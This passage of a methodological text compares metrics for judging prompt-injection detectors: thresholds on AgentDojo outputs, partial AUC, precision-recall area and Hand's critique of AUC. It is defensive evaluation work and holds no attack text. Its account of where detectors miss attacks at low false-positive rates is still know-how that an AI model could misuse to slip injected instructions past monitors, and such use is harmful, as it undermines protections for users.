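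The AgentDojo set has 585 benign outputs, so about six can score above the threshold. Liu replayed every task once for each of three attack templates and counted an output as benign only if the attack left it unchanged. Judging by the counts, the 585 are 195 outputs, each included three times, so the threshold depends on about two distinct outputs. Liu attributes the width of the Llama judge's interval to a few benign outputs with high scores. This interval is probably still too narrow, because the bootstrap treated the repeated copies as independent.

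An interval for this statistic has to include uncertainty about the threshold, which means choosing the threshold again on every bootstrap resample. Liu chose each threshold on the same benign outputs used to report the FPR, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because a deployed system needs a threshold before its traffic arrives.

### Partial AUC

A partial AUC averages over a range of low false-positive rates instead of relying on one point. For FPRs from 0 to $r$, it is the area under that part of the ROC curve:

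$$\text{pAUC}(r) = \int_0^r \text{TPR}(u)\,du.$$

Dividing the area under the ROC curve between FPRs of 0 and $r$ by $r$ gives the average TPR over that range. This average is also the chance that a random attack outscores a benign prompt drawn at random from the highest-scoring fraction $r$ of benign prompts. For FPRs up to 10%, it is 0 for detector C and 0.81 for detector D. *Quantitative maps of genetic interactions in yeast* uses this average with the same 10% limit, because researchers can follow up only the first few candidates on a ranked list. The paper also reports the TPR at 1% FPR.

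Some software instead reports McClish's standardised version, which *omicsNPC* uses to put partial AUC on the same scale as ordinary AUC:

$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{\text{pAUC}(r) - r^2/2}{r - r^2/2}\right).$$

The standardized partial AUC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. It is 0.47 for detector C and 0.90 for detector D. The raw partial area for D is only 0.081, so a report has to state whether it uses the raw or standardized version, as well as the range of FPRs.

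With 200 benign prompts, the partial AUC up to an FPR of 10% uses the top 20 benign scores, so it is usually less erratic than the TPR at an FPR of 1%. But a detector that catches no attacks below an FPR of 2% and all of them above it has an average TPR of 80% over this range, even though it is useless to an operator who can accept an FPR of at most 1%.

The two measures can also lead to different conclusions about which test is better. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes McClish's comparison of CT scan readings made with and without the patient's clinical history. The difference was significant at an FPR of exactly 10% but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

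### Precision–recall area

A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall, the share of attacks caught. The area under the curve is the average precision over thresholds set at each attack's score. Unlike AUC, this area depends on how common attacks are.

| Share of prompts that are attacks | Useless score | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.80 |

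The precision–recall area ranks D above C in both rows, and the second row shows how badly C would perform if attacks were rare. An area computed on a balanced test set doesn't apply to traffic with one attack per 1,000 prompts. An evaluator can correct for this by using the expected share of attacks in the precision formula, but the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

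It is a common belief that the precision–recall area is simply better than AUC when one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this is wrong. If $t$ is the score of a random attack and $F(t)$ is the share of all prompts scoring above $t$, then

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\text{FPR}(t)], \qquad \text{PR area} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right].$$

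Dividing by $F(t)$ gives more weight to false positives at high thresholds, where the detector flags few prompts. Suppose an attack scores just below a benign prompt, and a developer swaps their scores. With $m$ attacks and $n$ benign prompts, AUC rises by $1/(mn)$ wherever the pair is in the ranking. The precision–recall area rises more if the pair is near the top.

The choice of measure therefore depends on which mistakes matter. An operator who investigates only the highest-scoring prompts has good reason to care most about errors among those prompts. McDermott and colleagues argue that when missed attacks do much more harm than false alarms, a measure should give more weight to mistakes at low scores, however rare attacks are.

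Precision–recall area can also favour subgroups where positives are more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with positive rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose the best of 15 small random changes to the scores. The AUC in the 1% group fell when they chose by precision–recall area, but rose in both groups when they chose by overall AUC. Tests on four real datasets gave mixed results where the groups had similar positive rates, but showed the same bias where the rates were further apart. Developers who tune a detector by precision–recall area could therefore improve it for a channel with many attacks while making it worse for one with few.

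### Hand's objection to AUC

In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) makes the more basic objection that AUC measures different classifiers by different standards. The argument starts from how serious each kind of error is. If missing an attack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag any prompt with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. The best threshold changes with this ratio.

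An evaluator who doesn't know the cost ratio could average the loss over a range of plausible ratios. Hand shows that AUC is equivalent to such an average, but the weight on each ratio depends on how many prompts the detector scores near the corresponding threshold. If a detector gives many prompts about a 1% chance of being an attack, AUC puts a lot of weight on the 99:1 ratio, while for another detector it may put almost none there. The relative cost of the two errors depends on the problem, so it shouldn't change with the detector. Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of costs for every detector.

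Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the objection doesn't affect AUC as a measure of ranking. The chance that a random attack outscores a random benign prompt has the same meaning for every detector. They also show that AUC can measure average loss consistently if the threshold isn't always the best one. If the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen prompt, and all balances between the two kinds of error are equally likely, the expected loss with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts is

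$$\frac14 + \frac{1-\text{AUC}}{2}.$$

Detectors C and D both have an expected loss of 0.30 by this formula. This resolves the objection that AUC is inconsistent, but the formula assumes that the operator sets the threshold by picking a prompt at random. Few operators would do that, so the equal losses give little reason to expect the two detectors to be equally useful.

In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure …?*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) restate the objection without using costs. They accept that AUC is coherent when an operator flags a fixed share of cases, such as the 1% that a review team has time to read. But AUC treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which they consider seldom if ever appropriate. They recommend measures based on counts of correct and incorrect decisions, such as TPR and FPR, once the operator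 knows the share or the threshold.

AUC is still useful before anyone knows the threshold. Hand acknowledges that it requires no choices from the user, so different researchers get the same result from the same data. AUC also uses every score, so its estimate is more precise. With 200 attacks and 200 benign prompts, an AUC of 0.90 has a 95% margin of about ±0.03, while the TPR at 1% FPR could be off by 20 percentage points. AUC is therefore a reasonable way to compare many candidate scores on a small development set. McDermott and colleagues also consider it suitable for comparing models when the eventual use is unknown.

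An early comparison of AUCs can lead researchers to discard the score that would have worked best at a low FPR. Hand cites a 1998 study by Provost and colleagues that compared several classifiers on ten datasets. A single classifier was best at every threshold on only one of those datasets. To reduce the risk of discarding the best score, researchers can keep several candidates with similar AUCs and compare their TPRs once there are enough benign prompts.
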